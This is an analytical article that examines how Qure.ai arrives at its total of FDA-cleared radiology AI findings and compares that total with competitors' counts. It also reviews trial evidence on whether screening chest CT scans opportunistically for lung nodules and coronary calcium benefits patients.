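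Other companies also combine calcium scoring with lung analysis from a single scan. *Aortic Quantitative Analysis Software Cleared by FDA* (Hodson, 2026) describes Coreline Soft's AVIEW products, which detect lung nodules, score coronary calcium and measure the aorta on chest CT. HeartLung's AI-CVD, whose clearance Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported in January, has ten modules, including calcium scoring and measurements of the lungs and liver. Qure.ai may still have the longest list of chest findings.

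## What counts as an FDA-cleared finding

Qure.ai counts "findings", but the FDA does not. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry for qER-CTA has no field for the number of abnormalities the software can report, and the agency's public list of AI-enabled devices has one entry per device. To check the figure of 40, an outsider has to reconstruct it from the indications for use and Qure.ai's own announcements.

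### Device, clearance, indication, finding and output

Qure.ai's announcements sometimes use "device," "clearance," "indications for use" and "output" interchangeably, though they mean different things. A device is a product that the company submitted to the FDA, such as qXR-PTX-PE. A clearance is the FDA's decision on one submission. 510k Database's *K230899 qXR-PTX-PE* lists a single decision, dated 22 August 2023. The indications for use are the statement attached to that decision. For this device, they cover triage of adult chest X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), or both. An output is what the software sends to the user, in this case an alert about the X-ray.

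Qure.ai said this clearance covered "two critical findings", according to Imaging Technology News (2023), so a single clearance for one device added two findings to the count.

"Indication" is ambiguous. The FDA agrees to one statement of indications for each device, but in everyday medical usage an indication is a single condition that justifies a test or treatment. A company can therefore count several "indications" in one FDA statement, as Qure.ai does.

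Qure.ai doesn't define "finding" in its announcements. The best working definition is an abnormality, body region or measurement that the company lists separately within a clearance. This definition is loose, but a narrower one would not fit all of the company's claims.

The company has also called each finding a "clearance". An October 2025 release is headlined *Qure.ai Continues Pace of US Growth With 19th FDA Clearance*, but its text refers to "19 FDA cleared findings". The FDA had cleared eight Qure.ai devices by then, so the headline figure is more than double the number of devices. Imaging Technology News' *Four FDA clearances and 61 EU MDR CE tags achieved for AI* (2024) likewise counts more clearances than devices. It covers the eighteen months to February 2024, when the FDA cleared only three of the company's devices. The total is four if qXR-PTX-PE counts twice.

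### Rebuilding the total

The company's total has more than doubled in just over a year:

| Date | Company's total | Qure.ai devices cleared by then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 19 findings | 8 |
| February 2026 | 26 indications across nine products | 9 |
| 23 September 2026 | 36 findings | At least 9 |
| 30 November 2026 | More than 40 findings (40 on the website) | At least 11 |

The next table counts the findings for each device. Most of the descriptions come from the FDA's documents and Qure.ai's page *Information Security and Medical Device Regulation*. The plain count adds one for each abnormality, region or measurement in the description, except that a nodule and all its features count as one, as do coronary calcium and all its features.

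| Device | FDA decision | Task | Findings claimed | Plain count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qER | 17 June 2020 | Flags head CTs with suspected bleeding, mass effect (pressure on the brain), midline shift or skull fracture | 4 | 4 |
| qER-Quant | 30 July 2021 | Measures bright areas in the brain, the lateral ventricles and midline shift | Not stated | 3 |
| qXR-BT | 21 December 2021 | Helps check the position of a breathing tube | Not stated | 1 |
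| qXR-PTX-PE | 22 August 2023 | Flags X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung or fluid around the lung | 2 | 2 |
| qXR-CTR | 22 September 2023 | Measures the width of the heart relative to the chest | Not stated | 1 |
| qXR-LN | 22 December 2023 | Marks suspected nodules on X-rays | Not stated | 1 |
| qCT LN Quant | 16 August 2024 | Measures solid nodules that the user has found on CT | Not stated | 1 |
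| qER-CTA | 8 September 2025 | Flags suspected blockages of large arteries in the brain | Not stated | 1 |
| qXR-Detect | 16 January 2026 | Marks suspicious regions on X-rays and sorts them into six categories | 6 | 6 |
| qCT Lung | 2026, date unknown | Finds, describes and measures nodules on CT | 10 | 1 |
| qCT CAC | 2026, date unknown | Scores coronary calcium on CT | Not stated | 1 |

The claim that qER has four FDA-cleared findings comes from Diagnostic Imaging's *Qure.ai Secures 4-in-1 FDA Clearance for AI-Powered CT Imaging* (2020). The figure for qXR-Detect comes from the February release, *Qure.ai Nets Six New Indications Cleared by the FDA*.

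The plain count is 20 findings for the first nine devices, compared with the 26 Qure.ai claimed, and 22 for all eleven, compared with the more than 40 it claims. Most of the larger gap comes from the two new programs.

Five of the missing findings date from before October 2025, when the plain count would have been 14 and the company claimed 19. At least two ways of counting would explain the difference, though both could be wrong. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Qure.ai's AI CT software* (2024) lists four kinds of diameter and an estimated volume doubling time among the outputs of qCT LN Quant. If each of those counted as a finding, along with volume, the device would contribute six findings instead of one, and the total would be 19. The total would also be 19 if Qure.ai counted the five main types of bleeding in the skull separately and counted the anatomical landmark that qXR-BT locates as a second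 finding for that device.

The increase to 26 doesn't add up either. Nineteen findings plus the six for qXR-Detect make 25, and there was no tenth device to account for the 26th. Qure.ai may have made a mistake or recounted an older device. For example, it could have counted qER-CTA, which examines two stretches of artery, as one finding in October and two in February.

#### Where the last findings came from

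The rise from 26 to 36 findings matches qCT Lung's ten. The two ways of reaching 19 show that such a match could be a coincidence, but the November figures suggest that September's 36 included qCT Lung. Otherwise, adding its ten findings would have brought the total to 46, and qCT CAC would have raised it to at least 47. Qure.ai would then be unlikely to put 40 on its homepage, unless it had dropped some older findings from the count.

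The FDA therefore probably cleared qCT Lung before 23 September, though the records in *Qure.Ai Technologies* can't confirm this inference.

If so, qCT CAC accounts for the rest, which is four findings if the total is exactly 40 and at least five if it is more. Coronary calcium is one abnormality, so the company must have counted some of the program's outputs separately. Pennic describes an overall score, four risk groups and a breakdown across the main coronary arteries. Calcium scoring usually divides those arteries into four, so counting each one would bring the total to 40, and adding the overall score would make it 41. Counting the four risk groups instead would also give 40, but it makes less sense because a patient can only be in one of them.

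### Texture as a finding

Neither Pennic nor Hall lists qCT Lung's ten findings. They describe six features: the nodule itself, texture, spiculation, calcification, volume and diameter. Splitting texture into solid, part-solid and ground-glass would make eight, and two more measurements would make ten. The ten must include several features of the same nodule, unless the clearance covers abnormalities that the announcement leaves out.

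One reasonable test for counting findings is whether each can occur without the others. A patient can have a skull fracture without bleeding, or bleeding without a fracture, so it makes sense to count them as two findings. Spiculation and ground-glass texture occur only as features of a nodule or some other abnormality, so by this test they are descriptions of a finding, not separate findings.

"Ten findings" suggests that the software looks for ten different things, but there is a case for counting texture separately. A program can locate every nodule and still mislabel their textures, so texture needs its own test, and the label can change how soon a patient comes back for another scan. A company that has done that testing might reasonably want credit for it. "Ten separately tested functions" would be a fair description if Qure.ai had tested all ten.

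The case for counting each measurement as a finding is weaker because some measurements contain the same information. A nodule's effective diameter usually means the diameter of a sphere with the same volume, so a nodule of 268 mm³ has an effective diameter of 8 mm, and either number can be calculated from the other. Counting both would add to the total without giving a physician any new information.

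### The same nodule on X-ray and CT

Suppose a patient has a 12 mm nodule that shows up first on a chest X-ray and then on a CT scan. Although it is the same nodule, the FDA treats the software for each type of scan as a separate device with different evidence. A clinic that has only an X-ray machine would benefit only from the X-ray program.

The nodule can reasonably be counted twice, to show how many tasks the FDA has cleared the company's software to perform, or once, to show how many kinds of abnormality the software can help with. Counting it once is closer to what people usually mean by "comprehensive".

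Qure.ai appears to count a finding again each time another of its devices covers it. It added all six categories of qXR-Detect to its total in February, although qXR-LN already marked lung nodules and qXR-PTX-PE already covered two conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Two devices also cover midline shift, which qER flags and qER-Quant measures.

The overlap is large for lung nodules. qCT Lung's ten findings and at least one each for qXR-LN and qCT LN Quant make at least 12, or nearly 30% of the company's total. The lung category of qXR-Detect would add another. The plain count falls from 22 to 12 specific items plus the six categories of qXR-Detect if each condition or measurement counts only once and the bright areas that qER-Quant measures count as bleeding.

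### The six categories of qXR-Detect

The categories of marks are lung, pleura, bone, "Mediastinum & Hila & Heart", hardware and other. The mediastinum is the space between the lungs, and the hila are where blood vessels and airways enter them. A mark in the bone category could indicate a broken rib or a tumour, and the physician has to work out which. qER's skull fracture alert is much more specific.

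A broad category can also cover many more conditions, and the "other" category has no natural limit. In the February release, Amit Gupta, a radiologist at University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center, puts the number of potential findings on a chest X-ray at more than 100. Counting qXR-Detect as six findings may therefore understate its range, but the FDA summary doesn't list the conditions in each category, so it's impossible to tell from the summary by how much.

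Qure.ai's count of six categories also depends on how it grouped the anatomy. The predicate device, Chest-CAD, covers the same anatomy in seven categories because it separates the heart from the mediastinum and hila. If Qure.ai had kept that division, its February total would have been 27, even if the software marked the same spots.

The evidence varies from one category to another. Qure.ai tested the software by itself on X-rays mostly from 40 US states, with three experts marking the suspicious regions. The FDA summary gives the area under the curve for that test, and also the localization scores from the study with 18 readers:

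| Category | Software alone, area under the curve | Readers without the software | Readers with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.893 | 0.727 | 0.791 |
| Pleura | 0.950 | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| Mediastinum, hila and heart | 0.891 | 0.686 | 0.777 |
| Bone | 0.879 | 0.712 | 0.813 |
| Hardware | 0.958 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Other | 0.915 | 0.798 | 0.833 |

Readers improved most on bone, by about 0.10, and hardly at all on hardware such as tubes and wires, where the gain of 0.01 was small compared with the uncertainty in either score. The software was very good at recognizing which X-rays contained hardware but less good at marking where the hardware was, with a localization score of 0.771, its lowest for any category. Bone and hardware each add one to Qure.ai's total, although the software noticeably helped readers only with bone.

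An average for a category can also hide a weakness within it. If a test set has 90 rib fractures and 10 bone tumours, and a program marks 84 of the fractures and 2 of the tumours, its sensitivity is 86% for the bone category but only 20% for tumours. Reporting a separate result for a condition, such as skull fractures, avoids this problem. A hospital interested in one condition should ask how many examples of it were in the test set and how many the software found.

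### The claim to be the most comprehensive

In February, Qure.ai described its chest X-ray clearances as the most comprehensive in the world, and in November it extended the claim to chest care in general. The total of more than 40 findings only weakly supports the claim, partly because it includes head findings. The three qER devices account for at least eight of those by the plain count, so the company's own total for the chest is probably in the low thirties.

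Its competitors also make broad claims, but they count in other units:

| Company | Unit | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qure.ai | Findings | More than 40 | All its devices, for head and chest |
| a2z Radiology AI | Findings | 26 | Three triage devices for CT of the abdomen and pelvis |
| Aidoc | Indications | 14 | Triage of acute conditions on CT, mostly in the abdomen |
| HeartLung | Modules | 10 | One device that takes measurements from CT, mostly of the chest |
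| DeepHealth | Categories | 4 | One detection device for chest X-rays |

a2z has the clearest unit. Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026) reports that each finding had its own definition and performance test. Some of the definitions include a threshold, so an aortic aneurysm counts only if it is at least 5 cm across. Even so, a2z's numbers don't line up with Aidoc's. a2z counts fractures of the sacrum or tailbone separately from other pelvic fractures, whereas Aidoc has a single entry for pelvic fracture. If both programs flagged the same broken bones, a2z would still be one ahead.

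The FDA had newly cleared 11 of Aidoc's 14 indications, and the other three were older, according to a January release from Aidoc (2026). In the release, Aidoc calls the product the first comprehensive foundation model AI in healthcare. (A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks.) Elsewhere Aidoc claims to have "the most FDA-cleared CAD solutions", meaning software for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. The two companies' claims don't necessarily conflict, because Aidoc could have the most solutions while Qure.ai had the most findings.

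The number of findings can change even within one product, such as HeartLung's AI-CVD. The company advertises ten measurement domains, according to the cardiology magazine DAIC (2026), but the indications in the FDA's clearance letter (2025) list eleven. The letter's device description has only ten entries because it puts calcium in the aortic wall and in the valves on one line. AI-CVD would have 17 if the four chambers of the heart, the two large vessels, muscle, and the two kinds of fat were all counted separately. Qure.ai must have split its results in a similar way to get ten findings from a nodule program.

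If only specific items count, HeartLung might be ahead. Qure.ai's devices cover six in the chest: breathing tube position, collapsed lung, fluid around the lung, relative heart size, nodules and coronary calcium. Eight of the eleven modules in HeartLung's AI-CVD measure something in the heart, the lungs or the large vessels of the chest. But AI-CVD only takes measurements, and its indications exclude diagnostic interpretation. It would not point out a nodule, and qXR-Detect's broad categories include many conditions that AI-CVD doesn't address. Which company has the wider range depends on whether a measurement should count as much as a detected disease.

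Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) lists DeepHealth's four categories: nodules, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities of the mediastinum and hila, and abnormalities of the pleural space. In Qure.ai's scheme, nodules and consolidation would both fall under "lung", so DeepHealth would have three categories. DeepHealth has no category for bone or hardware, so it covers less of the chest than qXR-Detect, but a physician learns more from a mark labelled "nodule" than from one labelled "lung".

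The totals could soon become even harder to interpret. Reuter (2026) reports in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that Aidoc is developing a tool to draft preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings. The FDA has given the tool breakthrough status, which offers Aidoc closer contact with the agency during development and priority in review but doesn't allow it to sell the tool. If the FDA cleared the tool for all those findings, this one product would have more than twice Qure.ai's current total.

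A fair comparison of companies would cover one body part and one type of scan, and use a shared list of conditions with size thresholds. Each condition would count once per company, however many devices covered it. Triage, detection, diagnosis and measurement would need separate columns. The products would also have to run on the same scans, with results for each condition, because otherwise a company could get credit for something its software does badly.

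Even then, a hospital would care how common the conditions are. Suppose one program covers three conditions that make up 60% of the abnormalities on a hospital's chest scans, and another covers twenty that make up 10%. If they are equally accurate, the first would mark six times as many abnormalities. The second could still be worth having if radiologists tended to miss the rarer conditions it covers.

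## Whether looking for more on a chest scan helps patients

A chest CT ordered for a suspected blood clot can also show a lung nodule or calcium in the coronary arteries. If the radiologist notices a nodule while looking for the clot, it is a chance finding, but if the hospital runs qCT Lung on every chest CT to look for nodules, finding the same nodule is the result of opportunistic screening. *Methodology for a fully automated pipeline of AI-based body composition tools* describes opportunistic screening as the systematic use of images obtained for reasons unrelated to the main clinical question.

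Organised screening starts by choosing people, not scans. A health service invites a group at raised risk, tests them on a schedule, and monitors the results. (In breast cancer screening, "opportunistic" has a different meaning. *Breast cancer screening in the Czech Republic* uses it for mammograms outside the organised programme, and warns that they lead to too much additional imaging.)

A screening programme needs evidence that it does more good than harm, but a chance finding doesn't have to be justified in advance. *Increased use of diagnostic CT imaging increases the detection of stage IA* examines a Danish hospital that began using CT much more freely and found more early lung cancers, many of them by chance. The study argues that a practice set up mainly to make incidental findings should meet the standards of a screening programme. A hospital that installs qCT Lung and qCT CAC should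 meet them too, because it has decided to look for such findings.

### The case for checking both organs

Pennic describes the appeal of qCT CAC as revealing heart risk "without extra imaging". The case for checking every chest CT for both nodules and calcium depends on four claims:

1. Nodules and coronary calcium often go unreported.
2. Software catches what readers miss, with a tolerable number of false alarms.
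3. Treating what the software finds prevents deaths.
4. The gains outweigh the added scans, biopsies, worry and overdiagnosis.

Trials have shown that finding lung cancer early saves lives among heavy smokers, but it is unclear how many important nodules radiologists miss on CT. There is good evidence that physicians fail to act on coronary calcium, but no completed trial shows that pointing it out on routine scans prevents heart attacks.

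### What goes unreported

Fisher, Vandehei and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting the Presence of Coronary Artery Calcium in the Final Impression*, found coronary calcium on 63% of 5,043 routine chest scans. They also found that statin use was more appropriate when radiologists mentioned the calcium in the final impression, the summary of their report. The study used old records, so this link may partly reflect the amount of calcium. Radiologists are probably more likely to mention heavy calcium, and physicians more likely to treat it.

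Radiologists can also report calcium without software. Since 2017, professional guidance has recommended that they report it on every chest CT without contrast, according to Guideline Central's *Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring Of Noncontrast Noncardiac Chest CT Scans* (2017). A grade of none, mild, moderate or severe is enough. But *Coronary Artery Calcification on Non-Cardiac Gated CT Thorax Scans* suggests that physicians may dismiss a verbal grade as something they can't act on, and a number might be harder to ignore.

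The evidence is weaker for nodules. Fujifilm's reader study showed that chest radiologists find more nodules with software, but a third of the scans in its test set contained nodules, so it doesn't show how many cancers go unreported in practice. Radiologists may also deliberately leave out a nodule they have seen, such as a 3 mm one that needs no action.

Qure.ai has some evidence on missed cancers, but it comes from X-rays rather than CT scans. *FDA cleared chest x ray AI shows great promise in missed lung cancer detection*, a page on the company's website, describes a retrospective study at University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center of cancers that radiologists had missed. CT shows far more than X-rays do, and a study of missed cancers cannot measure how often the software would raise a false alarm in other patients.

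### Two ways to raise a false alarm

Software can mark a blood vessel as a nodule, but a radiologist can usually dismiss that error in seconds. It can also mark a real nodule that is only a scar. This counts as a success in a detection test, but the patient may need a year or more of follow-up scans to establish that the nodule is harmless.

*What is the balance of benefits and harms for lung cancer screening* reports that about half of the people screened have nodules, and that most of the nodules needing follow-up turn out to be benign. A more sensitive detector will therefore produce more false alarms by flagging benign nodules, even if it never mistakes a blood vessel for a nodule.

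Calcium raises this problem less often, because any calcium in a coronary artery is a sign of disease. The software can still be wrong about whether calcium is present. In *Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium* (Sandhu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist checked the results for 194 patients in whom an algorithm had found calcium, and confirmed it in 173. About one result in nine was wrong, which would be a lot if letters went to patients without a check.

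### The lung cancer screening trials

Two large trials support CT screening for lung cancer. The US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) compared low-dose CT with chest X-rays, and the Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial compared it with no screening. The figures below come from *Circulating Biomarkers for Early Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Carcinoma Detection*, *Lung cancer in the emergency department*, and the review of benefits and harms. A pack-year means smoking a pack a day for one year.

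| | NLST | NELSON |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 | 13,195 men and 2,594 women |
| Smoking history | At least 30 pack-years; former smokers had quit within 15 years | Less intense smoking accepted |
| CT scans | Three, a year apart | At the start and after 1, 3 and 5.5 years |
| Deaths from lung cancer | 20% fewer | 24% fewer in men, 33% fewer in women |
| False positives, as a share of all scans | 23.3% | 1.2% |
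| False positives, as a share of positive scans | 96% | 56.5% |

NELSON had too few women for the 33% reduction among them to be conclusive. But *Stage- and histology-specific sensitivity for the detection of lung cancer* reports a reduction of only 8% among men in the NLST, so women must have benefited more than men in that trial too.

In the NLST, about 243 of every 1,000 CT scans were positive, of which 233 were false alarms and 10 showed cancer. The review of biomarkers calls 96% the trial's "false-positive rate", which is easy to misread as the share of all scans that were wrong. It is the share of positive scans that were false alarms. In NELSON, about 21 of every 1,000 scans were positive, with 12 false alarms and 9 cancers.

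NELSON therefore found nearly as many cancers per scan with about a twentieth of the false positives, mainly because of its follow-up rules. In the NLST, almost any nodule over 4 mm made a scan positive. The NELSON researchers measured nodule volume and put patients with doubtful nodules in an intermediate group. These patients had another scan about three months later, and only those whose nodules were growing quickly were investigated further. Almost 10% of NELSON scans fell into this group, and those patients also had to come back and wait for an answer, so *Lung cancer in the emergency department* overstates the case when it claims that the 1.2% resolves doubts about screening.

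*To Screen or not to Screen* notes that screening in the NLST prevented one lung cancer death for every 320 people screened, whereas the Italian DANTE trial found no survival benefit. DANTE is weak evidence against screening because it was small. It had 2,472 participants, according to *Progress and prospects of early detection in lung cancer*. If half of them had CT screening and it worked as well as in the NLST, screening would have prevented about four deaths, too few for the trial to detect.

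### Why the results may not carry over to everyone scanned

The screening trials enrolled people whose age and smoking put them at high risk. Hospitals also scan young people, people who have never smoked, and people who are already seriously ill.

The balance of benefit and harm depends heavily on a person's risk of lung cancer. In the NLST, screening prevented one death for every 320 people scanned three times, and those 960 scans gave about 224 false positives. If another group had a tenth of the lung cancer risk but just as many harmless nodules, and screening reduced deaths by the same percentage, preventing one death would mean screening 3,200 people, with about 2,240 false positives.

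The review of benefits and harms reports that 0.06% of false-positive results in the NLST led to a major complication after an invasive procedure. That is roughly one such complication for every seven deaths prevented. In the lower-risk group, the ratio would be more than one complication per death prevented. Both ratios are rough, and stricter follow-up rules would improve them, but they show why the same scan can be worthwhile for a heavy smoker and not for a healthy 45-year-old.

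The trials also compared people who had CT scans with people who didn't. A patient whose scan is analyzed by qCT Lung has already had the CT, and a radiologist will read it with or without the software. The software can help only by finding cancers the radiologist would have missed, so its benefit is a small part of what the trials measured. Those cancers are likely to be small or faint, and some might have been found on a later scan in time for treatment.

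The trials tested repeated scans, but many hospital patients have only one. A cancer too small to see on that scan will not show up a year later unless someone orders another.

However, opportunistic screening is cheaper to start than a screening programme, because the patient has already made the trip and received the radiation. It could also reach smokers who never respond to a screening invitation. Giving their existing scans an extra check seems a good idea, as long as the hospital also offers them regular screening.

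### Follow-up rules

What happens to a nodule after the software marks it depends mostly on two sets of rules. Lung-RADS, from the American College of Radiology, is for people in lung screening programmes. The Fleischner Society, a group of chest imaging specialists, wrote its 2017 guideline for nodules found by chance in adults aged 35 and over. It doesn't cover patients with known cancer or weakened immune systems. For a single solid nodule on a first scan, the rules are roughly as follows:

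| Size | Lung-RADS | Fleischner, low risk | Fleischner, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 mm | Next yearly screening scan | No routine follow-up | Optional scan at 12 months |
| 6 to 8 mm | Scan in 6 months | Scan at 6 to 12 months, then consider another at 18 to 24 months | Scans at 6 to 12 months and at 18 to 24 months |
| Over 8 mm | Scan in 3 months; more tests if 15 mm or larger | Consider a scan at 3 months, a PET scan or a biopsy | The same |

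qCT Lung looks for nodules from 4 mm up. Much of what it adds may therefore be nodules of 4 or 5 mm, for which neither set of rules usually requires an extra scan. If physicians follow the rules, these detections do little harm but also little good. If physicians order a scan for every mark, the hospital will drift back towards the false-positive rate of the NLST.

Measurement error can also put a nodule on the wrong side of the 6 mm boundary. A program that measures a 5 mm nodule as 6 mm can send a low-risk patient for a scan that the guideline would not otherwise call for.

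### Testing the software on real patients

Most evidence for AI-aided CT reading comes from reader studies such as Fujifilm's. A trial that randomly assigned ordinary hospital scans to be read with or without the software could track patients' outcomes, and it would separate the software's effect from that of CT itself.

A study of this general type, though without random assignment, covers Qure.ai's X-ray program qXR-LN. In April 2025, University Hospitals' *UH Cleveland Medical Center Activates AI for Early Lung Cancer Identification* (2025) announced a "clinical trial" that would count how many patients need follow-up CT scans and biopsies, and how many more lung cancers physicians diagnose early. DecenTrialz's *Evaluating the real world performance of an AI based lung nodule detection tool*, which appears to be the registry entry for this study, classes it as observational and lists a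 planned enrolment of 45,991 patients and dates from 24 June to 1 December 2025.

According to ClinicalTrialsFinder's copy of the record, the software reads X-rays that the hospital has already taken, and a radiologist then agrees or disagrees with its reading. The record dates from July 2025, before the study's planned end, so it doesn't show whether the study finished on time.

The study could still show the hospital how many of the X-rays marked by qXR-LN lead to a CT scan or a biopsy, and how many cancers are found. On the same assumptions as in the earlier example, the software would mark about 860 X-rays correctly and about 8,500 wrongly. Without a comparison group, though, the hospital could not tell how many of the cancers physicians would soon have found anyway, or whether the software helped anyone live longer.

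### Telling physicians and patients about calcium

There are better trials of what happens after software finds coronary calcium. In NOTIFY-1, Sandhu and colleagues ran an algorithm on old chest scans of 2,113 Stanford patients with no known cardiovascular disease and no previous statin prescription. It found calcium in 424. After further exclusions and a radiologist's check, the researchers told 86 patients and their primary care physicians about the calcium. A comparison group of 87 patients received usual care. The notification included an image of the patient's own calcium and the guideline advice on statins.

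Within six months, 44 of the 86 notified patients (51.2%) had a statin prescription, compared with 6 of the 87 under usual care (6.9%). The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The low rate under usual care also supports the claim that calcium on routine scans often prompts no action.

*AI Detection of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium to Enhance Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* (Huck, Blair and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from the AI INFORM trial at Mass General Brigham. The trial used HealthCCSng, whose maker helped fund the study. The 660 patients were 40 to 75 years old and had a median calcium score of 46. In the notification group, only the clinicians were notified of the calcium, by an email and an alert in the patient's record.

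| After 12 months | Notification (325 patients) | Usual care (335 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Started or intensified cholesterol-lowering treatment | 62.7% | 19.1% |
| Average change in LDL cholesterol | −17 mg/dL | −4 mg/dL |
| Had non-invasive heart imaging | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| Died of any cause | 9 | 2 |

LDL is the type of cholesterol that statins mainly lower, so its fall shows that many patients took the drugs they were prescribed.

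Nine patients in the notification group died, compared with two in the control group. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the trial's poster lists it without comment. It is hard to see how an email about calcium, or a year of statins, could have caused seven additional deaths, and only four of the nine deaths in the notification group were cardiovascular. With so few deaths and more than a dozen outcomes compared, chance is the most likely explanation, but the trial provides no evidence that notification saves lives.

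Neither trial separates the effect of reporting calcium from the effect of a reminder about cholesterol treatment. A physician may prescribe a statin because of the reminder alone. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to send the comparison group a reminder too, without mentioning calcium.

### Heart attacks and deaths

A rough calculation shows why these trials could not have detected a reduction in heart attacks. The *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026), which covers cholesterol and other blood fats, cites an estimate that treating 100 people for 2.5 years prevents one major cardiovascular event. In both notification trials, about 44 more patients per 100 started or stepped up treatment. If they all stayed on it, notifying physicians about roughly 230 patients with calcium would prevent one event in 2.5 years. In the AI INFORM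 notification group, that would have meant one or two fewer events. Patients with heavy calcium should benefit more because they are at higher risk.

A Stanford trial called NOTIFY was designed to measure heart attacks, strokes and deaths in people who had calcium scores above 100 on lung screening scans and were not on cholesterol-lowering treatment. BiotechHunter's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)* lists a planned enrolment of 40,000, with results due in 2032. The comparison group's physicians would have received a reminder of the prevention guidelines, which would have helped to separate the effect of the calcium finding from that of the reminder.

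The trial now seems unlikely to happen. BiotechHunter lists it as not yet recruiting, but a registry copy from Syfrah (2023), updated in February 2026, lists it as withdrawn. "Withdrawn" is probably the later status, because trials often go from not yet recruiting to withdrawn and rarely the other way.

A smaller trial, NOTIFY-PICTURE, may provide some evidence. It tested the effect of real-time notification on statin prescriptions and was the subject of an interview in the American College of Cardiology's *ACCEL Lite* (2026). Its researchers also plan to assess cardiovascular events over ten years, according to the review *Coronary artery calcium score*.

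#### Trials of dedicated calcium scans

Other trials have measured heart attacks and deaths, but with scans ordered to examine the heart. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced the results of one, CorCal Outcomes, on 31 August. Researchers randomly assigned 5,772 patients to statin advice based on either a calcium score or a standard risk calculation. After 4.2 years, 2.7% of each group had died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a procedure to reopen an artery. The hazard ratio was 0.99, with a confidence interval of 0.71 to 1.38, so the trial could not rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

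Patients in the risk calculation group were advised to start a statin more than three times as often as those in the calcium group, but only 23% of those advised kept taking it, compared with 62% in the calcium group. At those rates, about 70 or more people in the risk calculation group would have been taking statins for every 62 in the calcium group, which may explain why the event rates were similar. The trial suggests that using calcium scores can make people more likely to keep taking statins and spare others a prescription, but not that it prevents more heart attacks than a good risk calculation.

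Researchers in two Danish trials invited men to a heart check that included a calcium scan. In the first, DANCAVAS, they compared 16,736 invited men with 29,790 who were not invited and found no significant difference in deaths after about five years, according to AuntMinnie's *Cardiac screening including CT may not reduce mortality*. Only 62.6% of the invited men attended, which would have diluted any benefit.

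Medicom's *DANCAVAS 2 invitation to screening alone is not sufficient for outcome benefit* reports on the second trial, which included 31,268 men aged 60 to 64. After seven years, 9.33% of the invited men and 9.91% of those not invited had died. The hazard ratio was 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.03, so the invitation might have prevented some deaths or none. Major bleeding was 18% more common in the invited group, probably because physicians prescribed aspirin. Someone who learns they have coronary calcium may therefore receive a treatment that harms them, even if a statin would have helped.

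### What US cardiologists now recommend

In the 2026 guideline, Blumenthal and colleagues recommend that physicians consider incidental calcium when deciding whether to start or intensify cholesterol-lowering treatment. This applies whether a radiologist or "a validated artificial-intelligence–based algorithm" found the calcium. The recommendation is of the strongest class, but it rests on nonrandomized evidence.

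Some of that evidence links calcium on routine scans to later disease. AuntMinnie reports a study in which people with severe calcium on such scans had 5.22 times the risk of coronary heart disease. But finding even a strong predictor of disease does not necessarily change the outcome. The case for treatment is that statins prevent heart attacks in people at high risk, and people with calcium are at high risk, so statins should help them too. This inference is reasonable, and the guideline applies it to both starting and intensifying treatment.

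The treatment goals in Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) depend on the amount of calcium:

| Calcium | Goal for LDL cholesterol |
|---|---|
| Score of 1 to 99, or mild on a routine scan | Below 100 mg/dL |
| Score of 100 to 999, or moderate to severe on a routine scan | Below 70 mg/dL |
| Score of 1,000 or more | Below 55 mg/dL |

A score under 100 that is unusually high for the patient's age, sex and race calls for the stricter LDL cholesterol goal of 70. Under the guideline, physicians may also reasonably intensify treatment to bring LDL cholesterol below 55 when the score is 300 or higher. If qCT CAC uses the common cut-off of 400 for its top group, it would put patients with scores of 120 and 320 in the same group, although the guideline's recommendations for them differ.

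Blumenthal and colleagues also warn that routine scans can miss calcium in up to 24% of cases, so its apparent absence is no reason to stop or avoid treatment. Opportunistic scoring can therefore identify more people who may need statins, but it should rarely be used to rule out treatment.

### Overdiagnosis and other harms

Overdiagnosis means finding a real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. Unlike in a false alarm, the biopsy confirms the cancer, and nobody can tell which patients did not need treatment. *Metabolomic Fingerprinting for the Detection of Early-Stage Lung Cancer* gives an NLST estimate that 18.5% of screen-detected lung cancers were overdiagnosed. If the same rate applied to opportunistic screening, nearly one in five patients with a screen-detected cancer could have unnecessary surgery. The share could be higher among older hospital patients, who are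 more likely to die of something else first.

Overdiagnosis also makes early detection look better than it is. The Danish hospital's extra early cancers would be good news if late cancers had become rarer, but some of the early ones may have been harmless. On its page about missed cancers, Qure.ai mentions higher five-year survival as a benefit of early detection. Counting harmless cancers raises survival rates, and finding a fatal cancer earlier can also raise them without prolonging the patient's life. If a cancer kills a patient at 75, finding it at 69 instead of 74 means the patient survives six years after diagnosis instead of one, but still dies at the same age. Deaths in a randomized trial are the better measure because neither effect can distort them in this way.

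Follow-up scans add radiation, although a low-dose CT uses about 22% of the dose of a standard one, according to *Progress and prospects of early detection in lung cancer*. The risk from an extra scan is tiny for one patient but matters more across a country. AuntMinnie reports 19 million non-gated chest CTs a year in the US, so one extra follow-up scan for every 100 patients would mean 190,000 more scans.

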